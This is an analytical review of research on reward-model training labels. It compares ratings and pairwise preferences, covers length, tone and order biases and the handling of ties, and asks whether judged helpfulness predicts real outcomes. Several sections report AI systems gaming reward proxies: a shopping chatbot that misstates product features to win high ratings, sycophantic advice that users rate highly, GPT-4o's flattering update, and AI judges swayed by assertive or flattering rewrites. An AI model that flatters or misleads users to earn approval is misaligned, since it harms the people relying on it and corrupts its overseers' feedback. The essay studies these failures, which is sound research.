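In an invented example, raters compare 100 pairs of responses. In 60 pairs, one response is clearly more helpful, and it is the longer one half the time. The other 40 pairs are near-ties, but the raters have to choose, and they pick the longer response in 70% of them. The longer response therefore wins 58 of the 100 pairs (30 clear pairs and 28 near-ties), although length is unrelated to quality. If the raters could give both responses the same score, the near-ties would have no winner, and the longer response would win 30 of the 60 decided pairs.

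Real datasets have a skew of about this size. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer response matches 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models, and 57.7% of those in PRISM. This doesn't confirm the mechanism, because longer responses would win just as often if they were better in 58% of pairs. PRISM also doesn't fit the mechanism neatly, because its labels come from scores between 1 and 100, yet its skew is no smaller. On such a fine scale, two similar responses will rarely get the same score, so a slight preference for length can decide the pair much as it would in a forced choice.

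Ties remove the excess only if length has no effect on the scores themselves. If length adds 0.2 points to a rater's impression of a response, and the rater then rounds to a whole number, the longer response will score a point higher in about one near-tie in five. That is 8 of the 40 near-ties, and the other 32 stay level. Counting winners would show a smaller bias than before, with the longer response winning 38 of 68 decided pairs (56%). But the longer responses in the near-ties still score 0.2 points higher on average, and a regression model would learn that difference because it fits average scores.

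### Both labels from the same raters

Wang and colleagues collected preferences for the responses in HelpSteer2 in the same sessions as the helpfulness ratings. Raters first scored each response in a pair on helpfulness and four other attributes, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both as invalid but could not declare a tie. Three to five people labelled each pair. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences and rounded the result, so a pair could still score zero if the raters disagreed. The researchers dropped those pairs, 22% of the total, before training.

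The preferences correlate at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness score, but the two labels may be less interchangeable than that suggests. Each rater had recorded both helpfulness scores just before choosing, and few people would then pick the response they had scored lower. Averaging similar labels and dropping the most disputed pairs also raises the correlation.

When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters still had an overall preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons capture differences too fine for a five-level scale. Chance could account for some of these preferences. Suppose that each rater of an evenly matched pair chooses at random between the two "slightly better" options. Three raters would all agree a quarter of the time. With five raters, at least three must agree, and the analysis keeps the three most similar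 labels, so such a pair would always end up with a preference.

A training result is better evidence that the preferences contain something the ratings don't. A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and further training on the preferences raised its score to 93.7. When Wang and colleagues instead used pairs derived from the ratings for the further training, the four category scores averaged 92.9, so reusing the ratings in that form did not improve the model.

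The extra information need not be about quality. Raters who see no difference still have to choose, and these raters were instructed in writing to prefer the shorter response if the two were tied in every other respect. This reverses the result in the invented example: if raters pick the shorter response in 70% of near-ties, the longer one wins only 42 pairs in 100. However, the guidelines also include a sample pair in which the longer response is preferred. Both responses explain photosynthesis correctly, but the slightly better one is much longer and has numbered steps, and the sample explanation cites its formatting and additional facts as strengths. Because instructions like these can affect how raters treat length, the dataset is a poor test of whether forced choices normally favour longer responses.

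It does allow a direct comparison for another surface cue, the order of the responses. The second response won 41.6% of the preferences and the first won 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 points. The second had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, a gap of 5.4 points. If forced choices had made the raters more sensitive to order, the gap should be larger in the preferences, but it is slightly smaller. However, Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case neither gap is a bias. The raters also scored the two responses one after the other, so order could have affected the scores too.

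Most of the 5.1-point gap in the preferences comes from pairs where annotators judged one response only slightly better. They judged the second response slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, a difference of 3.7 points. We would expect this if order mattered mainly when the two responses were close in quality.

Wang and colleagues also asked raters to explain their choices, and had a language model classify the explanations. The model found helpfulness in 77.5% of them, style, such as friendliness or an authoritative tone, in 5.9%, and agreement with the user's views in about 0.3%. Wang and colleagues credit their guidelines for this focus on substance. But workers in Wu's study often justified choices they had never made, so explanations are weak evidence of what influenced a rater's choice.

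### Equal accuracy on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues had both ratings and preferences for the same responses, so they could compare training methods without changing the underlying data. They started every model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. The Chat-Hard part of RewardBench tests whether models can separate good answers from slightly better ones.

| Training signal | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
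|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings (regression) | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Preferences (regular Bradley-Terry) | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Preferences weighted by strength (scaled Bradley-Terry) | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Regular Bradley-Terry training gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. The scaled version multiplies the usual penalty by the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

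penalty = −m × log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

A near-tie then counts a third as much as a pair in which one response is much better. In the invented example, if the near-ties have a strength of 1 and the clear pairs a strength of 2, the longer response gets 55% of the total weight, down from 58%. So recording how strong each preference is may provide part of the advantage of ratings.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data doesn't matter much if training uses all the information in the labels. That seems right for accuracy on RewardBench. They picked each model's final version by its RewardBench score, so the 0.3-point difference between ratings and scaled preferences is not meaningful. But RewardBench does not measure reliance on shortcuts. Two models can reach the same accuracy even if one has learned to judge content and the other relies on bullet points that happen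 to accompany the better answers.

After training with Wang and colleagues' best reward model, an assistant's answers averaged 2,200 characters, up from 1,729. They think the extra text was meaningful, because the assistant's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also rose, from 38.1% to 57.6%. The reward model had learned from both ratings and preferences, so we can't tell which of them encouraged the longer answers.

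### Distractor features and AI judges

Tripathi and colleagues measured shortcuts in both ratings and preferences, using four open language models as judges. They took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, and recorded which one each judge favoured. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more learned or more flattering, with instructions not to change its factual claims, even wrong ones. A verdict counted as flipped if the judge then favoured the rewritten response.

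About 35% of the pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with 9% of the verdicts based on separate scores from 1 to 7. The rates hardly varied between the three styles, and the large judges did no better than the small ones.

In a second dataset, the only criterion was whether a response followed three formatting instructions. The same judges declared ties in 2% to 7% of comparisons, but when scoring, they gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. The prompts for both tasks named this criterion and told the judges to ignore length, so the difference in tie rates must have come from whether they were comparing or scoring, at least for these judges.

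The flip rates are harder to interpret because MT-Bench has no right answers to check against, and many of its responses came from much weaker models than o3-mini. A rewrite by o3-mini could improve the writing as well as the tone, so some flips may be sound judgements. Tripathi and colleagues had no control in which o3-mini rewrote a response without adding a distractor.

Verdicts also flip less easily with scores than with choices. A response that trails by one point has to gain two to overtake its rival. If the distractor raises its score by only one, the responses tie, and the change doesn't count as a flip. In a comparison, a small effect is enough to reverse a judge's slight preference.

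### Whether coarse scores only hide the cue

One objection is that scores on a seven-point scale flip less because they are less sensitive to every difference between responses, including differences in quality. Tripathi and colleagues describe each score as an average of the seven possible values, weighted by the probability that the judge gave to each. Two such averages would almost never be exactly equal, so the researchers presumably rounded them before counting ties. Rounding would discard small effects of tone, which makes the objection more plausible.

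One of their experiments answers part of the objection. They wrote responses that broke one, two or all three of the formatting instructions, made them more assertive and paired them with a response that followed all three. The comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when the assertive response broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of the scores barely changed. If the scores had not reflected the broken instructions, they would have been inaccurate too. But breaking one instruction out of three is a large and easily checked fault, and many differences in helpfulness are smaller.

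Another of their results suggests the opposite. They ranked the six models in MT-Bench from the judges' verdicts, made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, and ranked all six again. The low-ranked models climbed considerably with pairwise verdicts and moved much less with separate scores. However, the scores placed GPT-4 among the low-ranked models, so at least one far weaker model, such as Alpaca-13B, must have ranked above it, and the ranking may have been more stable because the scores contained little information.

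The clearest test comes from *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which examined six models that judge the quality of spoken audio, either by scoring one clip or by comparing two. The researchers changed one property of a clip at a time and collected both scores and comparisons from the models that could give both.

When the researchers made a clip 6 decibels louder, all five judges that could compare clips favoured the louder version, which won 57.8% of the time with ties counted as half. One of these judges, SQ-LLM, gave the two versions identical scores on its five-point scale yet preferred the louder one 59.1% of the time. When the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, the score from another judge, UniSRM, stayed the same in 86% of cases, but the padded clip won only 6.9% of comparisons.

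So a judge can give identical scores to most pairs, about as often as in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, and still have a strong preference based on the cue. A high rate of ties is weak evidence that a judge ignores a distractor feature. Ties may still help someone who trains a reward model on the scores, because the model can't learn a preference that never reaches its labels. But real differences may be lost too. In tests of richer against plainer wording, two judges' scores correlated only weakly with their own comparisons (0.10 and 0.14).

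Scores can also change when a cue is strong enough. Speakers in one test recorded the same sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices, and emotion affected the scores given by four of the five judges that scored single clips. SQ-LLM's scores fell by 0.43 standard deviations for sad speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed the usual pattern when clips were padded with silence. It scored the padded clips about half a point higher on a ten-point scale but showed no preference for them in comparisons, where it often declared a tie.

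Huo and colleagues asked 15 people to judge some of the same pairs, and these listeners preferred the louder clip about as often as the models did. The experiment shows that coarse scores can hide a model's preference for louder clips. It doesn't show whether human ratings hide this preference as much, because the listeners weren't asked to score single clips.

### How far people's ratings and choices agree

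People seem to avoid ties less strongly than AI judges do. In *Peering Through Preferences*, the workers who ranked 500 pairs of responses called 30.9% of the pairs equal. A separate group rated the same responses from 1 to 7, and its scores were equal for 40.8% of the pairs. Tripathi and colleagues' AI judges declared far fewer ties, although the pairs they compared were designed to be equal.

*Peering Through Preferences* finds that ratings and rankings disagree about 60% of the time, but the breakdown for the human labels is less striking.

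| Outcome | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements are pairs that tie in one format but not the other. Still, 40.6% agreement is not much better than chance, since two unrelated sets of verdicts with these proportions of ties would match on 33% of pairs.

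Much of this may be ordinary disagreement between people. The paper measures agreement between rankers with a rule that gives half a point when only one of two verdicts is a tie, and a fourth ranker agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Ratings and rankings agree 63.1% of the time by the same rule, so changing the format changed the verdict about as much as asking another person in the same format. But the format probably has some effect of its own, because each verdict in the comparison between formats combined three people's labels, and combined labels should agree better than one person's.

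A check of these data also found no length bias in either format. The preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, while responses with the top rating averaged 48.3 and those rated 3 averaged 49.7. Few other datasets have both kinds of label for the same responses and have been checked for a surface cue. This is a weak test, though, because one small model wrote all the responses with a limit of 128 tokens, so their lengths can't have differed by much.

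The paper is less clear about density. In its example, the rankers liked a dense response that the raters marked down, but its abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters favouring denser responses and rankers favouring accurate ones. So the example poorly supports any general claim about whether rating or ranking favours density.

Seeing two responses together may affect judgements as much as having to choose between them. In a further test, annotators saw both responses in a pair side by side and scored each from 1 to 7. The verdicts from these scores differed from those based on separate ratings 58% of the time, about as often as rankings did. HelpSteer2's raters also scored two responses in one sitting, so their ratings may be more like comparisons than one would expect from the format.

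The test format can also favour one kind of training. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings by GPT-3.5 and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses by a small assistant. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, the reward model trained on rankings raised the assistant's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people scored each response on its own, the gains were 4.3 points with rankings and 5 with ratings. RewardBench consists entirely of comparisons, so it may favour reward models trained on comparisons.

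Giving the same people both tasks helps separate the effect of format from differences between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) did this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, with 33 computer science students and 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. At separate times, the students rated single responses from 1 to 5 and chose between the two responses in a pair, with the option of no preference. Neither task defined quality, so neither format had the benefit of a named criterion.

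The students' verdicts in the two formats matched 60% of the time and were opposite 12% of the time. The correlation between them was 0.55, far below the 0.90 in HelpSteer2-Preference, where people rated the responses and chose between them in one sitting. Some of the gap is due to the averaging and filtering of the HelpSteer2-Preference labels, not to the timing.

Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that ratings and preferences measure different things, but their data give this only limited support. Two students doing the same task agreed 54% of the time on ratings and 59% on preferences, so a student's own ratings and preferences matched at least as often as two students' answers to the same task. To show that the format changed students' answers, the study would also have needed to repeat one task, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

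Ratings and preferences were about equally reliable in this study. Agreement between the students was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences, where 1 is perfect agreement. The pairs they disagreed about most were largely different in the two formats. This complicates the invented example, in which a near-tie is a fixed property of a pair. However, with only two students per pair, much of the disagreement may be noise.

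Experts who judged paintings agreed more when they compared them than when they rated them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. Agreement between the experts' rankings, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

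Each expert compared every painting with about 24 others but rated it only once per quality, which would make the comparisons steadier even if a single comparison were no more reliable than a single rating. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons were still steadier when they used equal numbers of judgements. They also found that only ratings could show how good a painting was on a scale that applied to all of them. Their final scores use comparisons to order the paintings and the least disputed ratings to set the scale.

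A shared shortcut can make judges agree more often, so high agreement does not show that they are free of shortcuts. In the invented example, two raters who each pick the longer response in 70% of near-ties will agree on 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 50% for two raters with no such habit. The preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference had higher agreement than the helpfulness ratings after filtering (0.88 compared with 0.79), but this does not show that the preferences were less affected by shortcuts. The comparison also leaves out the pairs whose preferences cancelled out.

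### Training on ties

If the advantage of ratings is that they record ties, developers could keep using comparisons and record ties in those too. Many currently discard ties. Suppose the longer response is better in 36 of the 60 clear pairs in the invented example, instead of 30. The table shows what a Bradley-Terry model using only length would learn under three ways of handling the 40 near-ties.

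| Treatment of near-ties | Share won by the longer response | Lead in score for the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Raters must choose | 64% | 0.58 |
| Developers discard them | 60% | 0.41 |
| Each counts as half a win for both responses | 56% | 0.24 |

Discarding the near-ties removes the effect of the raters' habit from the data but leaves the correlation between length and quality in the clear pairs. Keeping them as ties removes that effect too, and also weakens the correlation, because they are examples in which extra length made no difference.

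Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study how a model comes to rely on an irrelevant feature in direct preference optimization, which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. They summarise earlier theory that identifies two ways this happens. Preferred responses may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may correlate with real quality. Collecting more comparisons from the same source does not fix either problem.

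A tie in their sense is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in an irrelevant feature. Each response wins half the time, so if m is the gap between their scores, the average penalty is

penalty = −½ [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)]

The average loss is lowest, at 0.693, when m is 0, and rises to 0.813 when m is 1. Training therefore pushes the two scores together. Because the two responses are equal in quality, the model can close the gap only by giving less weight to the irrelevant feature.

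If the model already scores both responses equally, training on the tie has no effect. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties on which the current model's two scores differ most. In one test, a small Llama model learned to recommend one of two hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, also predicted it in the training data. In the test data, those seven details predicted the worse hotel. The model's accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a similar test in which the safer response usually had more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

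A computer program made all these ties by swapping the seven irrelevant details or deleting the emojis, so the researchers knew that nothing important had changed. Nobody has an equally safe way to change the length of an answer. Human ratings could supply natural ties, since about 27% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 have equal helpfulness scores. But one response rated 3 may still be somewhat better than another rated 3, and training on them as equals would teach a model to ignore that difference along with any difference in length. Moya and colleagues leave the extension to ordinary preference data for future work.

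### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have trained reward models on human ratings and preferences for the same responses and measured how much each model relies on shortcuts such as length, tone or formatting. Wang and colleagues had such labels but tested accuracy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on the same labels and tested whether a model could detect a wrong prompt. Tripathi and colleagues tested for shortcuts in AI judges but didn't train a reward model.

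An initial comparison of the ratings and preferences would take little new work, because the HelpSteer2 labels are public and Bharadwaj and colleagues have already developed a test that adds one feature to a response and compares a model's choices with people's. Someone could train one model on the ratings and another on the preferences, then run that test on both.

The result would be hard to generalise, because HelpSteer2's raters had a written rule for breaking ties and gave both labels in one sitting. It would be better to collect new labels. Researchers could randomly assign people to rate single responses or compare pairs, using the same written definition of helpfulness, and include padded copies of some responses. They would need to report both the padding's average effect on scores and the number of verdicts it flipped, because counting only winners can miss a bias when scores are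 whole numbers. A third group that compared pairs and could declare ties would show whether any benefit comes from scoring responses singly or just from not having to choose.

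## Whether a response judged helpful did help

Even a well-designed comparison of ratings and preferences only shows how far the two judgements agree. To find out whether either is right, researchers have to look at what happened to the person who used the response. A good result alone doesn't show that the response helped, because the person might have done just as well without it. The best studies therefore assign people to assistants at random and compare the average results of each group.

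### Programmers' ratings and their speed

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with 243 programmers, about 80% of them students. Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could, alone or with one assistant. Some assistants suggested code as the person typed, and others answered questions in a chat window. A task counted as complete only if the code passed hidden tests. The models are long outdated, but the study recorded preferences, helpfulness ratings and performance for the same people.

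| Model | Time per task, compared with no assistant | Code suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

The three models rank in the same order by helpfulness rating as by the two measures of preference. They rank differently by time saved, because CodeLlama-34b had the worst ratings but saved people far more time than the smaller CodeLlama-7b. In this study, asking people explicitly about helpfulness did not bring their judgements closer to the measured benefit.

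Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't correlate with performance, but the evidence is weak. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table, and only the two CodeLlama models switch order between preference and performance. The difference between those two in accepted suggestions could be chance (p = 0.19). The difference in speed is better supported, at least in the chat window, where people finished tasks 22.8% faster with the larger model (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). No assistant significantly changed the number of tasks people completed.

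Participants also rated chat assistants as much more helpful than code suggestions, although people using the same model performed about equally well with either.

The participants' complaints suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. Of those who commented on its code suggestions, 54% mentioned missing context, compared with about 30% for the other two models. Its chat replies also took about ten seconds instead of five. Irrelevant suggestions and slow replies are real faults, so neither is a distractor feature in the usual sense, but they apparently affected the ratings more than they affected the work.

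These people gave their ratings at the end of the session, after using the assistant and testing their code. But each had worked with only one assistant, so they didn't know how long the same tasks would have taken without it. Experiencing the outcome is therefore not enough to judge whether the assistant helped.

One behavioural measure did better, namely whether an accepted suggestion was still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b lasted longer than those from CodeLlama-7b. A developer could record how long suggestions last without asking anyone for an opinion. However, people accepted very few of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions, and those few may have been unusually good.

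### Ratings before and after the outcome

In a shopping experiment from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), people rated the same conversation twice, before and after they learned how their purchase turned out. Each of the 200 participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about three products whose features they couldn't see. They decided what to buy, if anything, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product.

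Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on feedback that took the outcome into account. Both were versions of the same small Llama model. The feedback came from a larger language model acting as the customer, which compared two conversations and picked the better one. For the second chatbot, the larger model's input also included a simulated outcome of each purchase.

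To measure the real benefit, Liang and colleagues gave a purchase that failed the requirement a utility of −1 and no purchase a utility of 0. For a suitable purchase, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If a customer who needed an 8K television bought one for $1,000 when the cheapest cost $800, the utility was 0.8.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
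|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot left its customers much worse off. For that chatbot, the first rating did not correlate significantly with the customer's own utility (p = 0.47). Each rating scored a single conversation on a numerical scale, so scoring conversations one at a time did not reveal the problem. Comparing conversations had not revealed it to the AI judge either.

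Liang and colleagues explain this with two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given a model of the world that the conversation did not influence

A chatbot that describes a 4K television as 8K raises the user's expectations without improving the outcome, so training on immediate feedback rewards it for creating false hopes. Feedback based on simulated outcomes can remove that incentive even if the simulations are inaccurate, as long as the chatbot can't influence their errors. It could still reward bad advice if the simulation's model of the world has systematic errors.

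This is strong evidence that an immediate rating can miss a large loss, but the setting made the loss easy to miss. It depended on one fact that the customer could learn only from the chatbot. In many ordinary uses, such as editing a paragraph, the person can see most of what matters straight away. The researchers also generated the replies in advance for ten scenarios, so the 200 people saw far fewer than 200 different conversations.

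### Flattering advice

Someone who takes advice about a quarrel may never find out whether it was right, whereas a customer who is told something false about a television finds out on unpacking it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance.

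In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma posted to a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a response that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant for eight turns. The table shows how endorsement, compared with criticism, changed participants' answers on seven-point scales.

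| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the response | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, with the tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Dilemmas, with the stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

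People rated the endorsing responses higher but became less willing to apologise or change their behaviour after reading them. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

Workers tended to choose agreeable responses in HH-RLHF. Here each participant saw only one kind of response, and agreement still raised the scores, so the preference doesn't depend on a forced choice. Participants rated quality, not helpfulness, and asking about helpfulness might have weakened the effect. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, gives some reason to doubt this. In it, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants called the assistant objective about equally often whether it endorsed or criticised them. Someone who mistakes flattery for an honest assessment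 will probably call it helpful as well.

The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers told one assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Part of each difference may therefore come from harsh criticism, which could have made people too ready to apologise and lowered some of their quality ratings. The researchers found that people often read neutral responses as approval, which made a neutral condition hard to create.

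The experiments also don't establish how many participants were worse off. Reddit users had judged the dilemmas, but nobody independently judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. The main outcomes were intentions reported minutes later, not whether anyone apologised or the relationship recovered. The experiments show that a response can change a person's plans in a way its quality rating doesn't reveal, but they don't measure whether the response ultimately helped.

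### Approval in deployed assistants

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

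Thumbs-up ratings were still unreliable, even though they come from the person who asked the question, who doesn't have to guess what someone else would find helpful. A forced choice can't be to blame here either, because the user rates a single response, with no criterion named.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automatic tests also looked good, although none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

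This account doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automatic system to classify more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with another assistant, Claude. The system looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

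The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. When users had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, approval was well below average. In a typical case, someone sent a partner a message the assistant had written and then said "it wasn't me". But when users had adopted false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory, approval was above average.

This difference matters for anyone who plans to ask users later whether a response helped. The users who regretted a message had noticed the harm, and many of the signs the system checked for were expressions of regret, so their low ratings are unsurprising. Most of those with false beliefs still held them and saw no reason to complain, so a follow-up survey would have counted some of the worst conversations as successes.

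These cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and each one covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response.

The same paper contains a little evidence for naming a criterion. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses and used it to choose among 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit this kind of harm. Choosing the highest-scoring response did not change the rate of harmful responses much, so the reward model did not show the strong preference for them that users' ratings would suggest. However, it didn't reliably avoid them either, and the prompts were artificial. The model was also trained to favour honesty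 and harmlessness, so the helpfulness criterion may have contributed nothing to the result.

### Correcting a leaderboard for style

Chatbot Arena, which now calls itself Arena, ranks models by its users' votes. In August 2024, its operators tried to remove the influence of style from the ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds four features to the Bradley-Terry formula:

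P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β is the strength of a model, and each z measures how far the two responses differ in length, lists, headers or bold text. For length, z starts as the difference in token counts divided by their sum. Responses of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, while responses of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02. The analysis then normalises these values and estimates all the β and γ together.

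Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If normalising means scaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. When the analysis left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer responses tend to contain more lists.

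| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16, 10 | 14, 7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6, 6 | 4, 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6, 11 | 4, 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6, 18 | 5, 13 |

The two "mini" models fell furthest. The announcement also says that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but the model stayed in sixth place overall and gained only one place on hard prompts. LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone to the features.

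The corrected ranking isn't necessarily closer to how much the models helped people. LMSYS points out that length may correlate with quality, for example when a response to a reasoning question explains each step. Correcting for length would then remove some of the difference in quality too, as balancing training data by length can. The correction also removes only the effects of features that someone thought to count, so a confident tone would still affect the ranking. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a confident tone hid factual errors from the raters. To choose between the two rankings, someone would have to measure how well people did with each model.

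### Teaching scores and learning gains

The obvious way to measure tutoring is by how much better a student does on a later test, but researchers still rely mostly on judgements. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on language-model tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found many evaluations of teaching quality but much less evidence of human learning gains, particularly on whether students could apply what they had learned to new problems or remember it later. The studies with human students suggest that these tutors can improve learning, depending on how the lessons are structured, how engaged the students are and how researchers measure learning.

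*StudentBench* (2026) reports equal learning gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Expert reviewers also compared pairs of lesson plans on eight criteria, such as whether a plan addressed the student's earlier mistakes. But the researchers produced the alternative plans only for this review and never used them in the tutoring, so the results can't show whether students would have learned more from the plans the experts preferred.

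A detailed teaching score is still a proxy for learning, and it can contain cues of its own. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) reports that optimising such a score made an AI tutor worse. Its audit of 2,000 scenarios scored the tutor's decisions from −1 to 1. For one type of decision, the tutor averaged 0.37, but random choices would have averaged 0.246 because the scoring scheme rewarded so many of the available options. Most of the tutor's apparent skill therefore came from the scheme.

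In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues propose measuring what students do with the feedback they receive, a step between judging the feedback and measuring the outcome. A hint that leads a student to correct an error has at least had an effect, but a tutor that gives away the answer would have the same effect.

### The limits of outcome measures

Style alone has little direct influence on a good outcome measure. Extra paragraphs don't make code pass a hidden test, and a confident tone doesn't change a television's resolution. However, relying on outcome measures also has serious drawbacks.

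Outcomes vary widely for reasons unrelated to the assistant. In the programming study, tasks took 358 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 153 seconds. If that is the spread between people, an experiment would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 60 seconds. Detecting a 20-second difference between two assistants would require about 900 in each group. Few AI developers could run a timed experiment for every label needed to train a reward model.

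Outcomes are also weak evidence about single responses. The programmers completed 888 tasks but saw 5,204 code suggestions and 1,055 chat replies. When someone finishes a task quickly, we can't tell from the time which suggestions helped. To train a reward model on outcomes, a developer would need some way to divide the credit among the responses.

A model trained on outcomes could learn shortcuts too. In the programming study, assistants cut the time for data-handling tasks by 26.3% but increased it by 11.4% for algorithm problems. If a developer labelled each response by whether the task went well, a model could predict many labels from the type of task alone. It would then seem accurate but couldn't help choose between two responses to the same request.

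Even a direct measure of benefit can reward the wrong behaviour. In the shopping experiment, buying nothing had a utility of 0, while the chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16. A chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would therefore have scored higher, even if a suitable product had been available every time.
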